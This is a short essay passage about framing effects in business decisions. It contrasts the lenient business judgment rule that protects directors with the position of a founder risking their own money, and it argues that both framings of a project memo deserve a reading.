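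The legal standard for directors is less demanding than the standard in this argument. American courts generally leave business decisions alone if directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, so directors can make many honest mistakes without breaching their duty to act for shareholders. A board that refuses a good project because a memo framed it negatively is therefore unlikely to be in legal trouble.

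An owner who runs the company with their own money is in a different position, because they both feel the loss and bear it. A founder can justifiably refuse the project if they value a calm year more than an expected $2.5 million. But the founder still has reason to read both memos first, because if the project seems frightening in one and like a rescue in the other, they don't yet know which feeling will last.
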